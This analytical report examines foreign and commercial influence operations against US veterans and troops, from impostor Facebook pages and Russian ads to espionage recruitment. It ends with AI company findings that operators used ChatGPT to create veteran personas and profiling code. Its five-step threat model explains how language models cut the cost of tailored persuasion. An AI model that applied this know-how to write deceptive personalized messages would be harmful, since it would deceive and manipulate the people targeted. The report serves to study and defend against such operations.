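# AI-personalized persuasion aimed at military veterans and service members

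## Who is targeted, and what personalized persuasion means

An influence operation is an organised effort to change what people believe or do while hiding who is behind it. Foreign governments and people out to make money have aimed such operations at American veterans and service members for more than a decade. At first they mostly used paid advertisements and impostor pages, which are social media pages that copy the name or look of a real organisation, such as a veterans' group. Everyone who followed one of those pages got the same posts. With a language model (an AI system, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that produces text and can hold a conversation), an operator can send each person a different message and respond when the person writes back. Personalized persuasion means fitting a message to its recipient, whether a machine or a human writes it.

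### The people in question

The United States had 17.3 million veterans in 2025, about 7 percent of civilian adults, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Situation of Veterans* (2026). The number is shrinking and was 17.0 million in March 2026, according to the bureau's monthly series *Population Level* (2026). Veterans are older than other adults on average and much more likely to be men, with women making up 12 percent. The 4.9 million who served in the Vietnam era or earlier are all at least 65. The largest group, 5.6 million, served after September 2001.

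The *Defense Manpower Profile Report* (2026) from the Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, estimates that 1,302,800 people are on active duty in fiscal year 2026 and 765,700 are in the Selected Reserve, the reservists and National Guard members who get priority for training and equipment. The actual numbers in March 2026 were slightly higher, at 1.35 million and 771,200, according to government data compiled in USAFacts' *How many troops are in the US military?* Together with veterans, they total roughly 19 million people, or somewhat fewer, because the labor bureau already counts reservists who have served on active duty as veterans. The National Conference on Citizenship's *2025 Veterans Civic Health Index* (2025) puts the "military-connected" population, which includes spouses and children, at over 100 million.

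### Why operators would want them

The reasons usually given for targeting veterans and service members are inferences by people who investigate these operations or defend against them, since the operators have rarely explained themselves. The figures support some of these reasons better than others.

Public trust in veterans is the reason most often given for targeting them. The House Committee on Veterans' Affairs' *Hijacking Our Heroes* (2020) describes how a veteran or veterans' organisation unknowingly shares a false story, the endorsement makes the next reader less inclined to check it, and each further share adds to the effect. Polling at least supports the premise that people trust veterans. Maese (2026), in *Majorities Across Parties Trust Veterans as Elected Leaders*, reported a June 2026 Gallup poll in which 70 percent of adults had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in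 veterans, against 61 percent for the military as an institution. Confidence in veterans was higher among Republicans (84 percent) than Democrats (61 percent), and among people aged 55 and over (79 percent) than those under 35 (57 percent). Confidence in the military divides the parties more sharply, with a 46-point gap in Gallup's *Confidence in U.S. Institutions Remains Near All-Time Low*. So someone posing as a veteran can expect the most trust from older Republicans, though most Democrats would also be inclined to trust them.

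The National Conference on Citizenship found that 72.9 percent of veterans voted in 2024, more than seven points above non-veterans. Age probably explains some of the gap, since older people vote more. The organization describes the 72.9 percent as a share of registered veterans, which can hardly be right. The Census Bureau (2025) found that 73.6 percent of voting-age citizens were registered and 65.3 percent voted, so nearly nine in ten registered Americans voted. If only 72.9 percent of registered veterans had voted, their turnout would be far below that average.

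Active-duty troops are less likely to vote than similar civilians. In 2024, 45 percent of them voted, according to *State of the Military Voter*, published by the Federal Voting Assistance Program (FVAP), the Pentagon office that helps troops vote. FVAP's *2024 Post Election Report to Congress* puts the figure for civilians with similar characteristics at 70 percent. Distance and slow mail explain part of the gap, but 60 percent of the troops who did not vote said they had not wanted to. The claim that the whole "military and veteran community" is more likely to vote, which the House Committee on Veterans' Affairs quoted with approval, is true of veterans but false of active-duty troops. An operator who wanted votes would therefore have little reason to target active-duty troops first.

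There is better evidence that veterans have standing in their local communities. According to the National Conference on Citizenship, they are 30 percent more likely than non-veterans to belong to civic groups, 40 percent more likely to contact public officials, and volunteer 35 percent more hours a year. Maese cites a count by the advocacy group With Honor Action that 752 veterans ran for Congress in the 2026 election cycle. Veterans who are this involved can reach people at town meetings as well as online.

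Shared identity is harder to measure. *Why the Kremlin Targets Veterans*, a 2019 commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argued that a strong sense of belonging combined with real grievances gives outsiders a way to gain influence. Veterans often have good reason to complain about how the government has treated them, and according to the commentary, Russian state media used those complaints to try to persuade them that no democratic remedy existed. The commentary relies on strategic reasoning and examples, and doesn't measure how many veterans were persuaded. The same writers had made nearly the same argument a year earlier about ethnic and other minorities, so it explains why veterans would be a target but not why they would be a special one.

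The last reason is access, which applies most directly to people still serving. They handle weapons, ship systems and classified documents, and they know where units are going. Access can continue after they leave the service. Many veterans keep security clearances for their next job, and 16.2 percent of employed post-2001 veterans work for the federal government, compared with 2.1 percent of employed non-veterans, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

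These could be excellent reasons for an operator to target veterans even if veterans are no easier to fool than anyone else. Whether they are easier to fool is a separate empirical question.

### Four aims

Writers on this subject tend to list different dangers together. Stars and Stripes, a newspaper for the US military community, summarized a 2019 investigation by the charity Vietnam Veterans of America as showing foreign agents who spread disinformation, sow political division, run scams through bogus charities and recruit spies. These are different activities with different victims, and evidence about one does not apply to the others.

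An operator may want to shift political opinion among veterans and soldiers themselves. The measure of success is then the persuasion effect, which is the difference in opinion or behaviour, usually in percentage points, between people who got the message and a comparison group who did not. A small effect can matter if the audience is large, since one percentage point across all veterans is about 170,000 people. But an operator who reaches only a few thousand veterans will not change an election with an effect of that size.

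An operator can borrow a veteran's credibility to persuade other people. The operator creates a persona (a made-up or stolen identity under which to post or write), gives it a service record, and addresses the general public. This relies on civilians trusting people who have served, and it can work without any actual veteran seeing or believing the post.

Recruiting or steering an individual differs from a mass campaign because one success can be enough. On February 14, 2022, a Chinese intelligence officer approached Jinchao Wei, a machinist's mate on the amphibious assault ship USS Essex, over social media. The officer posed as a naval enthusiast who worked for a state-owned Chinese shipbuilder, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Former Navy sailor sentenced to 16 years for selling information about ships*. Wei had a security clearance and knew about the ship's weapons and propulsion,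 according to the Justice Department, and a court later sentenced him to 200 months in prison for spying. Foreign operatives also use job offers. *Service Members and Veterans Face a New Cyber-Meets-Cognitive Battlefield*, by Chang, Becker and Meehan, describes Chinese recruiters who target American military aviators with postings that resemble ordinary defense-contractor jobs, and Iranian job sites that install malicious software when a service member tries to register.

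Finally, fraud is aimed at getting money, and it takes two forms that are easy to confuse. A swindler may go after a veteran's savings, or may use a soldier's photographs in a fake romance to take money from someone who has never served. The law may treat fraud differently from the political schemes. The House Committee on Veterans' Affairs thought it unclear whether impersonating someone online is illegal without financial fraud, whereas a romance scam most likely falls under the federal wire fraud statute.

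One aim can turn into another. A veteran who falls for a romance scam may end up with ruined credit, which can lead to blackmail or the loss of a security clearance. The committee's categories of victims also overlap. It separated veterans whom operators target directly from other people whom operators target by exploiting veterans. It put political propaganda from fake veterans' pages in the first group, even though it said those pages exist to exploit the authority that comes with a veteran's name.

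### The same message, sent three ways

A clinic that wants more veterans to get a flu shot could send everyone on its list the same generic message: "Free flu shots this Saturday, 9 to 5."

It could instead write two or three versions and choose who gets which. Patients over 65 would get the one about the stronger vaccine for older people, and parents of young children would get the one about not bringing flu home. This is microtargeting, which uses data about a person or their group to choose which prewritten message they see.

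Or the clinic could write to one man: "Hi Tom, I know you're on nights at the depot, so Saturday morning is no good. The nurse can do your flu shot Tuesday at 7, right after your shift." This is tailoring, which means writing the message itself to fit one recipient's traits, history or views. If Tom replies that last year's shot made him ill, the next message can address that.

Targeting and tailoring can be used separately. A campaign can microtarget people with ready-made advertisements, which is how most political advertising has worked, and a chatbot can tailor its replies to whoever uses it without targeting anyone. A message to Tom that uses his name and nothing else is barely tailored. When someone reports that "personalization" did or did not work, it helps to know which of these they tested.

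The example is benign, though Tom might reasonably wonder how the clinic knew about his shifts. A sender who lies about who they are can use the same technique.

### Five steps from data to effect

A threat model is a description of what an attacker has to do to succeed. For personalized persuasion it comes to five steps:

1. Obtain data about the person, by copying public profiles, stealing records, or buying them from a data broker (a company that collects and sells personal data about people who are not its customers).
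2. Build a profile, which turns those records into a guess about who the person is, what they care about and what might move them.
3. Write the message.
4. Deliver it, as an advertisement, a post, a comment or a private message, so that the person actually sees it and trusts the sender enough to read on.
5. Get an effect: a changed opinion, a share, a payment, a stolen document.

Many states, including the United States, run operations of this kind or want the means to. *Pentagon Document* (Biddle, 2025) describes a wish list in which US Special Operations Command asks for systems of cooperating AI agents "to increase the scale of influence operations" abroad. The command says that these operations do not target Americans. In the wish list, it complains that the online world moves too fast for military personnel to engage an audience adequately, which means the bottleneck is staff time.

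A language model saves staff time, mostly at steps two and three. To tailor a message to one sailor, an operator used to need an employee who could read the sailor's posts, work out what he was worried about, and write to him in convincing English. Operators could always afford this for one valuable target but not for ten thousand, which is a large part of why older campaigns wrote for groups. A model can summarise the posts and draft the message in seconds, then keep up the correspondence for weeks with thousands of people at once. The saving therefore matters more for mass persuasion and fraud than for recruiting a single well-placed sailor, where a government would have paid for the employee anyway.

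AI changes step one less, because someone still has to obtain the records. But disorganized records are worth more to a buyer who can use AI to read them.

AI-generated text helps least with step four, reaching the audience, because better writing does not by itself give an account more followers. *Junk News on Military Affairs and National Security* (Gallacher, Barash and colleagues, 2017) offers some evidence of how hard veterans can be to reach. It mapped 12,413 Twitter accounts around three websites that carried Russian-linked content for military readers. It sorted the accounts into groups and gave each pair of groups a logarithmic score, based on the ratio of actual ties to the number expected if ties were spread evenly. The veterans and military group scored 5 with itself, 3 with conservative politics, and 0, the lowest score on the map, with the group of Russia-focused accounts. The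 pro-Kremlin accounts therefore had almost no direct ties to veterans. Their material could still have reached veterans through the conservative accounts, since the score does not capture indirect routes.

Winning a veteran's trust is a similar problem. A model helps a persona use the right slang and stay patient, but a wary veteran will also look for mutual friends, an account that is several years old, and perhaps someone who remembers the supposed comrade from the unit. Text generation provides none of these, so the operator still has to build or steal the account and keep it running until the platform notices.

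Suppose an operator sends 10,000 messages, one recipient in 100 reads the message with any attention, and one reader in 50 does what the operator wants. The operator has then persuaded two people. If writing becomes almost free and the operator sends 100,000 messages, the total rises to twenty, provided that the platform does not shut the accounts down first, which is more likely at that volume. Twenty people may be plenty for a fraudster or a recruiter, but they are far too few to move public opinion. An operator with that aim also needs a larger share of recipients to read the messages and a larger share of readers to be persuaded.

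## Investigations of campaigns aimed at veterans and soldiers before generative AI

Most of what the public knows about mass campaigns aimed at American veterans comes from three inquiries: a 2017 Oxford mapping study, a two-year search by an investigator at Vietnam Veterans of America (VVA), and a 2020 congressional report that drew on both. The inquiries shared data and a researcher, so their findings are not fully independent. The evidence on serving soldiers is separate, consisting mainly of criminal cases and statements by armed forces, and mostly concerns people whom an operator approached one at a time.

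### Mapping the audience for military junk news

Gallacher and colleagues started their Twitter map from three websites for military readers: Veterans Today, Veterans News Now and South Front. In late 2013, Veterans Today began publishing material from a journal of the Russian Academy of Sciences, and at about the same time Veterans News Now began carrying articles from a Moscow think tank. South Front's owners registered it in Moscow in 2015. The researchers called what these sites published "junk news", which includes extreme, hyperpartisan and conspiratorial material as well as outright falsehood.

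Over one month in the spring of 2017, the researchers collected 28,467 Twitter accounts that followed and mentioned the three sites. They narrowed these to a well-connected core of 12,413 accounts with a k-core reduction, which repeatedly removes accounts that have fewer than a chosen number of ties to the others until all the remaining accounts have enough. Software grouped the accounts that followed similar people, and human reviewers checked the labels. One of the eight groups, with 2,106 accounts, was "veterans and military".

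Every account was included in the sample because it had contact with the three sites, so the map cannot show what share of veterans ever saw them. Within this audience, veterans made up 17 percent of the accounts but supplied only 1 percent of the links to junk, state-sponsored and military-themed propaganda sites. The conservative politics group made up 13 percent of the accounts and supplied 31 percent of those links.

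The results on Facebook looked similar. The researchers gathered 11,103 public pages and about 8.2 million posts from the previous year, and sorted the links in those posts by type of source. On both the military and veterans' pages, 7 percent of links went to junk news and 92 percent to professional journalism. Junk news made up 14 percent of links across the whole sample and 22 percent on pages of the political right. Links to the three original websites made up 0.2 or 0.3 percent of what the military and veterans' pages shared.

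The researchers concluded from this that people in the military and veterans are "among the most sophisticated news consumers", a phrase that Military Times (2017) repeated. The data do not support this conclusion. The Facebook sample consists of pages rather than people, and the military and veterans' groups include pages for VA hospitals, the Coast Guard and the American Legion, which are very unlikely to post conspiracy theories. The 7 percent figure therefore describes what institutions publish and provides very little evidence about what individual veterans and service members read.

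The study's summary overstates the danger. It describes "significant and persistent interactions" on Twitter between military people and Russia-focused accounts, among others, but the study's own map shows almost no direct ties between those two groups. On Facebook, the three sites were not especially influential. State-sponsored and junk material there tended to depend on "amplifier" accounts, which share a great deal that nobody else passes on.

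Newspapers mostly reported the Oxford study's summary. The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Russian 'ecosystem of junk news' targeted the military, Oxford study found* opened with the statement that Russia had exploited social media to target current and former troops, and it quoted Philip Howard, one of the researchers, on content "deliberately crafted for U.S. veterans and active military personnel". The study showed that three sites published content written for that audience and republished Russian material, but it did not trace who directed or funded the sites or examine whether any reader believed them.

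### The impostor page

The Military Times article also reported complaints from VVA, whose staff had been receiving partisan spam from automated accounts. VVA is chartered by Congress and has about 86,000 members, most of them elderly. Kristofer Goldsmith, an Iraq veteran who worked on policy for VVA, became an investigator more or less by accident. *VVA Investigative Report* (Goldsmith, 2019) describes what VVA's inquiry had found by then.

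In August 2017 he was helping to run VVA's social media when he came across a Facebook page called "Vietnam Vets of America", which used VVA's logo and linked to a European web address. He assumed it belonged to members overseas. He told the House Committee on Veterans' Affairs that he had thought of offering the page's creators a job because it was so well made.

Goldsmith changed his mind after reading an article on the page's website about a proposed presidential budget that would cut some veterans' benefits. The Facebook post sharing it urged followers to express their outrage. The article was true, but a Stars and Stripes reporter had written it in May 2017, and the people behind the page had copied it word for word and changed the date to September. Goldsmith recognised the trick because he followed veterans' legislation for a living, but a Vietnam veteran with health problems would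 have seen an urgent warning from what looked like his own organisation.

The article was effective for its particular audience but required almost no writing. The operator needed to know which real news would frighten disabled veterans and needed a name they trusted. A language model would have saved little work on the article, but it might have helped with the page's own posts, in which Goldsmith noticed grammatical errors typical of someone who had learned English as a second language.

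Sources disagree about how fast the impostor page grew. According to its "About" tab, which the House Committee on Veterans' Affairs quoted from VVA's report, the page went from 30,000 followers on November 1, 2016 to 196,567 in October 2017. VVA's real page took seven years to get about 137,000 likes. The committee also wrote that the impostor gained nearly 200,000 followers in the two months between VVA's first complaint and the page's removal. That contradicts the "About" tab's figures, which allow a gain of at most about 167,000. Goldsmith's testimony put the final following at nearly a quarter of a million. The "About" tab's account is the most specific, though the operator may have supplied the starting figure. A follower count also doesn't measure how many followers were veterans, or how many were real.

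Facebook took the page down in October 2017, after reporters and members of Congress took an interest in it. In February 2018 Goldsmith found a successor called "Vietnam-Veterans.org", with a new logo and the same content. He then found a dormant page from 2015 that had used VVA's logo as its profile picture. Whoever registered the successor's website had forgotten to hide the registration details, which pointed to Plovdiv, Bulgaria, and a name that may have been a pseudonym. The same person had accounts on Twitter, Instagram, Google and Reddit, nearly all aimed at American veterans.

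This is good evidence that one operator in Bulgaria ran several impostor pages over at least three years, but not that he worked for a government. Air Force Times described the page as the work of a Bulgarian "troll farm" that had tried to destabilise the 2016 election, which goes well beyond what Goldsmith told Congress.

### From one page to thirty countries

After Goldsmith looked at one impostor page, Facebook's recommendation system kept suggesting others, according to Coda Story. In 2018 Facebook began to display the countries from which people managed its largest pages, so he could check where a page that claimed to be American was run from. He found administrators in at least 30 countries, with concentrations in Eastern Europe and Vietnam.

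"Veterans Nation" had administrators in Vietnam, Brazil and Ukraine and none in the United States. "Veterans of Vietnam", with nearly 160,000 followers, had administrators in Russia, Ukraine and Italy. Three websites about the war and veterans' benefits helped make it look genuine. Its operators also controlled a closed group that asked Vietnam veterans about their military experience. A list of where each veteran served, in the veterans' own words, would help anyone who wanted to write to them individually. Goldsmith did not establish what the operators did with the answers.

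The pages typically mixed angry political posts with soothing ones, such as craft or animal videos, because both kinds attract likes and comments, which bring in more followers. A large following made a page look official. Many pages then sold things to their followers. One, "Vietnam Vets Unite", sent them to an Amazon store with counterfeit VVA coins. The political posts often set soldiers against another group. Several contrasted the football player Colin Kaepernick, who knelt during the national anthem, with players who had left football to enlist. Others set veterans' needs against immigrants'. Not all of the pages leaned right. "Vietnam Veterans Advocacy Group", which had more than 100,000 followers, shared only pro-Obama and anti-Trump articles.

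Some operators also posed as individual veterans. They invented staff members of respected organisations, sent friend requests to the fairly small circle of people who lobby on veterans' policy, and joined private groups. In some groups they became moderators, which let them delete what other members wrote. They recruited Americans with an interest in veterans to help run the groups, which made them look more legitimate.

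In October 2018, Coda Story put the combined following of the pages Goldsmith reported at more than 24 million, several million more than the number of veterans in the United States. The total must include many civilians, fake accounts or people counted once for every page they followed, and probably all three. Goldsmith told Coda Story that he saw no point in counting past 20 million, and called the impact tremendous. The figure counts only follows, so it does not show whether the pages had a large effect on opinion or none.

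His method of following recommendations is a good way to find more pages like the first one, but it does not produce a representative sample. His findings therefore do not show what share of all veteran-themed pages had foreign managers, or what share of a typical veteran's feed came from those foreign-managed pages.

### What fifty dollars bought

VVA counted at least 113 veteran-related advertisements by the Internet Research Agency, the Russian company that ran fake American accounts around the 2016 election. These were roughly 3 percent of the about 3,500 company ads that the House Intelligence Committee had published. Some of the 113 may not have been aimed at veterans. VVA's written summary says they all targeted veterans and followers of veterans' organisations, but Goldsmith told Congress that they were either directed at veterans or used veterans "as props" for other audiences.

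In one example of this targeting, an Instagram account called "american.veterans" paid to promote a photograph of a woman weeping over a coffin draped in an American flag. According to CNAS (2017), a Washington think tank, the headline was a phrase taken out of context from Hillary Clinton's testimony about the attack on American diplomats in Benghazi. The caption called her "Killary", said she would never understand such a loss, and invited the reader to buy a T-shirt and help a veteran.

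The New Republic reported that the agency paid just over 3,000 roubles, or about $50, to aim the post at nearly 18,000 "mostly-veteran" users, at least 500 of whom clicked. Reason (2017) reported 17,654 impressions and 517 clicks for what appears to be the same ad. An impression is one showing of an ad, and the same person can see it more than once, so it probably reached fewer than 18,000 people.

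With 517 clicks from 17,654 impressions, the click rate was 2.9 percent. The $50 spent works out to just under 10 cents a click.

"Mostly veteran" is an inference from how the agency chose its audience. It selected people connected with the Army Reserve, with two veterans' organisations, or with a fan page for Chris Kyle, the Navy SEAL whose memoir became the film *American Sniper*. The film was also popular with civilians, so the audience may have included many of them. Everyone selected saw the same picture and caption, so the agency microtargeted the message but did not tailor it to different recipients.

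The Maryland Institute for Technology in the Humanities (MITH) archive of the agency's ads shows how much the results varied. MITH's *Honoring the high cost paid by so many* (2016) records a related ad that sold T-shirts with the same line about grieving families. *It's wrong if you support Hillary Clinton* (2016) attacks Clinton's record on veterans' health care, and *Home of the Brave. Support our Veterans!* (2015) is a plain patriotic appeal. Another record from MITH (2016) is of an October 2016 ad for a page called "Veterans Come First".

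| Advertisement | Impressions | Clicks | Click rate | Roubles per click |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag-draped coffin, T-shirt offer | 17,654 | 517 | 2.9% | about 6 |
| Sister T-shirt ad | 3,600 | 109 | 3.0% | 6.2 |
| Clinton and veterans' health care | 9,819 | 2,668 | 27.2% | 0.4 |
| "Home of the Brave" | 1,721 | 6 | 0.3% | 150 |
| "Veterans Come First" | 0 | 0 | none | none |

The health-care attack got clicks at nearly eighty times the rate of the patriotic appeal. Grievances about medical care may interest people more than patriotism does, but these four ads cannot show that, because they also differed in date, account and probably audience. A rate of 27 percent is extraordinarily high for advertising, which suggests that "clicks" included likes or taps on the picture as well as visits to a website. The ad in the last row cost nothing because nobody saw it, so a count such as VVA's 113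 can include ads that never ran.

The 517 clicks are a poor measure of how many people the ad influenced. Someone who liked a page about Chris Kyle and clicked on an attack on Clinton may have made up his mind about her years before, or may have wanted the T-shirt. Another person might have clicked because the ad disgusted him. A third might have scrolled past without clicking but remembered the coffin on election day. Counting each click as a person influenced would include the first two and leave out the third.

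To measure persuasion, the agency would have needed a comparison group. Suppose it had shown the ad to 17,654 people, withheld it from the same number of similar people chosen at random, and then asked everyone how they meant to vote. With opinion split about evenly, the smallest difference the survey would have an 80 percent chance of detecting is roughly 2.8 × √(0.5/n), where n is the number of people in each group, which comes to 1.5 percentage points. To detect a one-point shift, the agency would have needed about 39,000 people in each group, more than twice the ad's entire audience. So even the agency probably had no idea whether this ad changed a vote, though it could see which ads got clicks and no doubt bought more of those.

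Reason took the figures as grounds for scepticism about the whole campaign. It pointed to an ad from "Army of Jesus", another of the agency's pages, that had 71 impressions and 14 clicks. The ads seemed so clumsy that its writer at first suspected a prank. This is a persuasive argument about paid advertising, but Goldsmith in effect replied that the ads were a "tiny fraction" of the activity and that unpaid posts reached far more people. The House Committee on Veterans' Affairs cited a count, prepared for the Senate, of 187 million likes, comments and similar responses to the agency's material on Instagram, 77 million on Facebook and 73 million on Twitter. Those totals include people who aren't veterans, and they have the same defect as clicks, but they do show that the ads were the smallest part of the operation.

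### Politics or business

Two Americans, one of them a Navy veteran, started the Facebook page "Vets for Trump" in 2015. They later hired a firm in North Macedonia to manage the page and increase its advertising revenue. In the spring of 2019, the Macedonians used their access under the contract to lock the owners out, and they kept the page until August. In that time its following grew from about 110,000 to about 131,000.

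Under its new managers, the page promoted President Trump's re-election, attacked the leading Democratic candidates and posted false information about who was eligible to vote. It singled out four Democratic congresswomen of color for racist and anti-Muslim abuse. When followers wrote to offer donations, the managers directed them to a PayPal account that the managers owned. A New Hampshire state legislator and the first chairman of a Republican veterans' group followed the page, and neither seems to have noticed who ran it.

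The Macedonians told VVA and the Washington Post that running the page was "just business". Goldsmith doubted this. They sold no merchandise, posted no links to websites full of advertisements and did not openly ask for money, so he thought the page probably cost more to run than it brought in. His point is reasonable but not decisive, because some businesses lose money and the owners could sell a page with 131,000 followers. Goldsmith told Congress that the motive was unclear, and it remains unclear.

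The Republican members of the committee, who dissented from its report, observed that what "Vets for Trump" posted outside the months of foreign control was much like the material the majority had labelled divisive. Goldsmith himself found that a similarly named page with fourteen American administrators and no visible foreign ones had posted identical content, often at the same moment. If they are right, the takeover changed who collected the donations much more than it changed what followers read, and investigators cannot identify a foreign operation from the opinions it posts.

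A page's managers also don't identify its sponsor. "Vets for Trump" acquired its Macedonian managers through an ordinary outsourcing contract. Goldsmith thought that odd combinations of managers' countries, such as Vietnam, Brazil and Ukraine, suggested an international conspiracy that might be larger than the known Russian one, but cheap freelance labour or a trade in pages with large followings could produce the same combinations. Russian-made images don't identify a page's sponsor either, because scores of accounts reposted the Internet Research Agency's old pictures, and someone selling counterfeit coins would copy whatever was already popular.

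Coda Story reported that some of the pages Goldsmith found were clearly run for money and others were not, but more often the motives were mixed. That is probably the most accurate summary available. The agency's own coffin ad sold real T-shirts, and investigators never found out who kept the proceeds.

### What Congress added

The House Committee on Veterans' Affairs held a hearing in November 2019 and asked Graphika, a social network analysis company, to estimate the scale of the problem. Vlad Barash, who testified for Graphika, was one of the four researchers on the Oxford study. He used that study's Twitter data, Goldsmith's list of Facebook pages, and archives Twitter had released of state-run accounts it had removed. Only the archives were new to the discussion. The 2019 CSIS commentary also took its account of online attacks on veterans from Goldsmith.

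In those archives, Barash found that foreign operations had been addressing American veterans and troops since at least 2011, five years before the 2016 election drew wide attention to the subject, and that their activity had increased after 2016. The messages took up subjects that matter to this audience, including support for the troops, homelessness and post-traumatic stress. Some inserted calls for violence into otherwise supportive posts. Barash acknowledged that such messages were a very small share of everything on the platforms. Because the archives contain only accounts that Twitter had detected and chosen to publish, the increase could partly reflect better detection.

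Two of his figures have often served as measures of reach. The first is the combined 18,298,968 followers of 41 Facebook pages, which has the same weaknesses as Goldsmith's 24 million. The second is the more than five million Twitter accounts that 2,106 others could reach. Those 2,106 accounts are the veterans and military group from the Oxford map, which included veterans' charities and government agencies. This group was the intended audience, so five million is the number of accounts that might have seen something if the group had passed it on, and the Oxford study found that it passed on very little.

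Phil Roe, the senior Republican on the committee, asked Barash whether scammers and propagandists target veterans at a higher rate than other people. Barash replied "Yes and yes," and explained that veterans are influential, which is a reason someone might target them more. The committee's report cites AARP, an organisation for older Americans, which found in 2017 that more than twice as many veterans as non-veterans had lost money to scam artists in the previous five years. That finding counts people who lost money, not everyone scammers approached, and Barash's answer included no comparable figure for propaganda. He was more careful about the evidence in general, and told the committee that the available data allowed only a "piecemeal" analysis. Twitter had confirmed that the same foreign operators were active on other platforms, but gave no figures.

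The committee's report, *Hijacking Our Heroes*, is most useful as a catalogue of methods and contains little evidence about their effects. When Roe asked FBI officials in January 2020 how well impersonation worked, they answered that criminals use it because it works. They explained more fully why so few cases end with a named culprit. Platforms often removed accounts before telling the FBI, so agents could no longer watch those accounts or trace their operators' other accounts.

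Fraud is the exception, because victims can count what they lost. According to the FBI, reported losses from romance scams rose from $211 million in 2017 to $475 million in 2019. The FBI believed that many other victims were too embarrassed to come forward. These figures cover all romance scams, though scammers often used stolen military photographs. Scammers in Nigeria copied soldiers' deployment pictures, joined online groups for bereaved military families, and courted widows who they knew had received life insurance. One set of fake profiles used photographs of Lee Zeldin, an Army veteran who was then a member of Congress, with his children to present him as a widower looking for love.

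People were using personalized persuasion on veterans' families long before generative AI, but they did it by hand. A romance scammer spent weeks or months on each victim, answering her messages and adjusting the story to suit her. This was profitable because one victim could bring in tens of thousands of dollars.

### Messages to soldiers and their families

States have also put this kind of effort into reaching individuals when the targets were valuable enough. In 2015 several people connected with the American military received threats from a group that called itself the Cyber Caliphate and claimed to belong to the Islamic State. "We know everything about you, your husband and your children," one message read, according to The New Republic. Fox News covered the threats as the work of the Islamic State, but reporters later established that the senders were Russian hackers. Goldsmith told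 the House Committee on Veterans' Affairs that the selection was not random, since one recipient was a reporter for Military.com and the others were prominent advocates for military families. If the hackers wanted to frighten military families in general, messaging a few people with access to the press was an efficient way to do it.

Ukrainian soldiers received threats in far greater numbers. The Associated Press reported in May 2017 that troops fighting in eastern Ukraine had for years been getting texts that urged them to desert or told them they would die. The senders almost certainly used cell-site simulators, devices that imitate a phone mast so that nearby phones connect to them. The operator doesn't need names or telephone numbers, because the texts go to phones near the device at the front.

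Liam Collins, a US Army colonel who had studied the war, described a more elaborate version in *Russia Gives Lessons in Electronic Warfare* (2018). Soldiers received a text saying they were surrounded and abandoned. Minutes later, their families received one saying their son had been killed, and immediately called or texted him. The soldiers then received another message advising them to retreat and live, and soon afterwards artillery struck the place where many phones had become active. The false death notice only had to be believed long enough for a relative to contact the soldier. Neither account establishes whether the texts alone ever caused a soldier to leave his post.

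In January 2017, July 2018 and February 2020, the Israeli military announced that it had uncovered networks of fake profiles in which Hamas operatives posed as young women and struck up conversations with soldiers. After some flirting, the operative would suggest continuing on a particular app, which was spyware that could copy the soldier's contacts and photographs, report his location and switch on his microphone. In the 2020 campaign, the operatives claimed to be recent immigrants to explain their poor Hebrew, and hard of hearing to avoid phone calls.

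Those excuses show that the operators felt weak in conversation. They could get photographs easily enough, but they struggled to chat fluently and patiently in the target's language. The Israeli military said that the apps had done no serious damage, but it had good reason to say so whether or not it was true, and outsiders could not check.

Chinese intelligence officers have more often offered work. Goldsmith briefly mentioned that they used fake accounts to befriend people in defense and looked for those with debts. Court records support his account. In 2017, a supposed recruiter on LinkedIn contacted Kevin Mallory, an Army veteran and former CIA officer who was behind on his mortgage. Mallory later sold secrets to a man who claimed to work for a Shanghai think tank, and in 2019 he received a 20-year prison sentence.

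The fullest account of the method comes from Jun Wei Yeo, a Singaporean who pleaded guilty in 2020 to acting as an illegal agent of China. According to the Justice Department, he set up a fake consulting company in 2018 using a real firm's name, advertised jobs, and received more than 400 résumés, about 90 percent of them from American military and government personnel with security clearances. He passed the interesting ones to his Chinese handlers. He also searched LinkedIn for people who seemed unhappy at work or short of money, and described the site as "relentless" in suggesting more of them. He paid an Army officer at the Pentagon at least $2,000 for a report on how an American withdrawal from Afghanistan would affect China.

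Facebook's recommendations had led Goldsmith from one impostor page to the next in much the same way. Yeo's job advertisement was more ingenious, though, because his targets compiled their own profiles, including their clearances and work history, and sent them to him.

More recent cases follow the same pattern. In April 2025 a court sentenced Korbein Schultz, an Army intelligence analyst, to seven years in prison. A man who claimed to represent a geopolitical consulting firm had contacted him through a website for freelance work soon after Schultz received his top-secret clearance. The man first gave him a modest assignment on what Taiwan's defenders might learn from the war in Ukraine. The requests became more sensitive over the following months, and Schultz supplied at least 92 documents for about $42,000. Also in April 2025, the National Counterintelligence and Security Center warned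 current and former government employees about Chinese intelligence officers posing as consultants, headhunters and think tanks.

In July 2025 the Justice Department charged two Chinese nationals with working for China's intelligence service to find possible recruits in the US Navy. According to prosecutors, one of them photographed a bulletin board at a Navy recruiting office in California listing the names and home towns of new sailors. Jinchao Wei, the sailor whom a supposed naval enthusiast approached online in 2022, was sentenced in January 2026.

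Unlike with the Facebook pages, courts have established who was approached in these cases and what he then did. Schultz and Wei handed over documents, and prosecutors could count the payments. But these cases don't show how often such approaches succeed. The 400 résumés Yeo received are a rare record of how many people answered a false advertisement, but nobody has published how many soldiers received a flattering message from a consultant and deleted it.

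## What AI companies and researchers have found in operations that use language models

No public case shows a language model writing messages aimed at individual American veterans. In the closest published cases, some operators used AI to pose as veterans or soldiers to a general audience, and others used it to profile and write to particular people in Syria and Iran.

Earlier investigators lacked much of this evidence. Goldsmith could see only what the impostor pages published. When an operator drafts material with OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, the company has a record of every request, including requests for material that never appeared online. The companies therefore know much more about how an operation worked than about what it achieved. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the company can no longer see an operation once it goes live.

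### Invented veterans

In June 2025 OpenAI announced that it had banned a group of ChatGPT accounts of Chinese origin after a tip from Meta. OpenAI's *Operation “Uncle Spam”* (2025) describes a network that mostly wrote comments on American politics for sites such as X and Bluesky. The network argued both for and against tariffs, so its operators presumably cared more about provoking arguments than about trade. They also used OpenAI's image generator to make logos for their personas, concentrating on US veterans critical of the Trump administration. One Bluesky account posted under a logo for "Veterans for Justice".

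These personas borrowed veterans' credibility to address the public. OpenAI did not report any attempt to reach veterans themselves.

The operators did, though, repeatedly ask ChatGPT for code to collect profiles and follower lists from X and Bluesky, and for help working out people's characteristics and the organisations they belonged to. Obtaining data and building a profile are the first two steps towards a personalized message. OpenAI thought the operators might have wanted to sort people into categories, but it reported no messages written for particular individuals. The operators may have planned to write some, or they may only have wanted to know which accounts were worth replying to.

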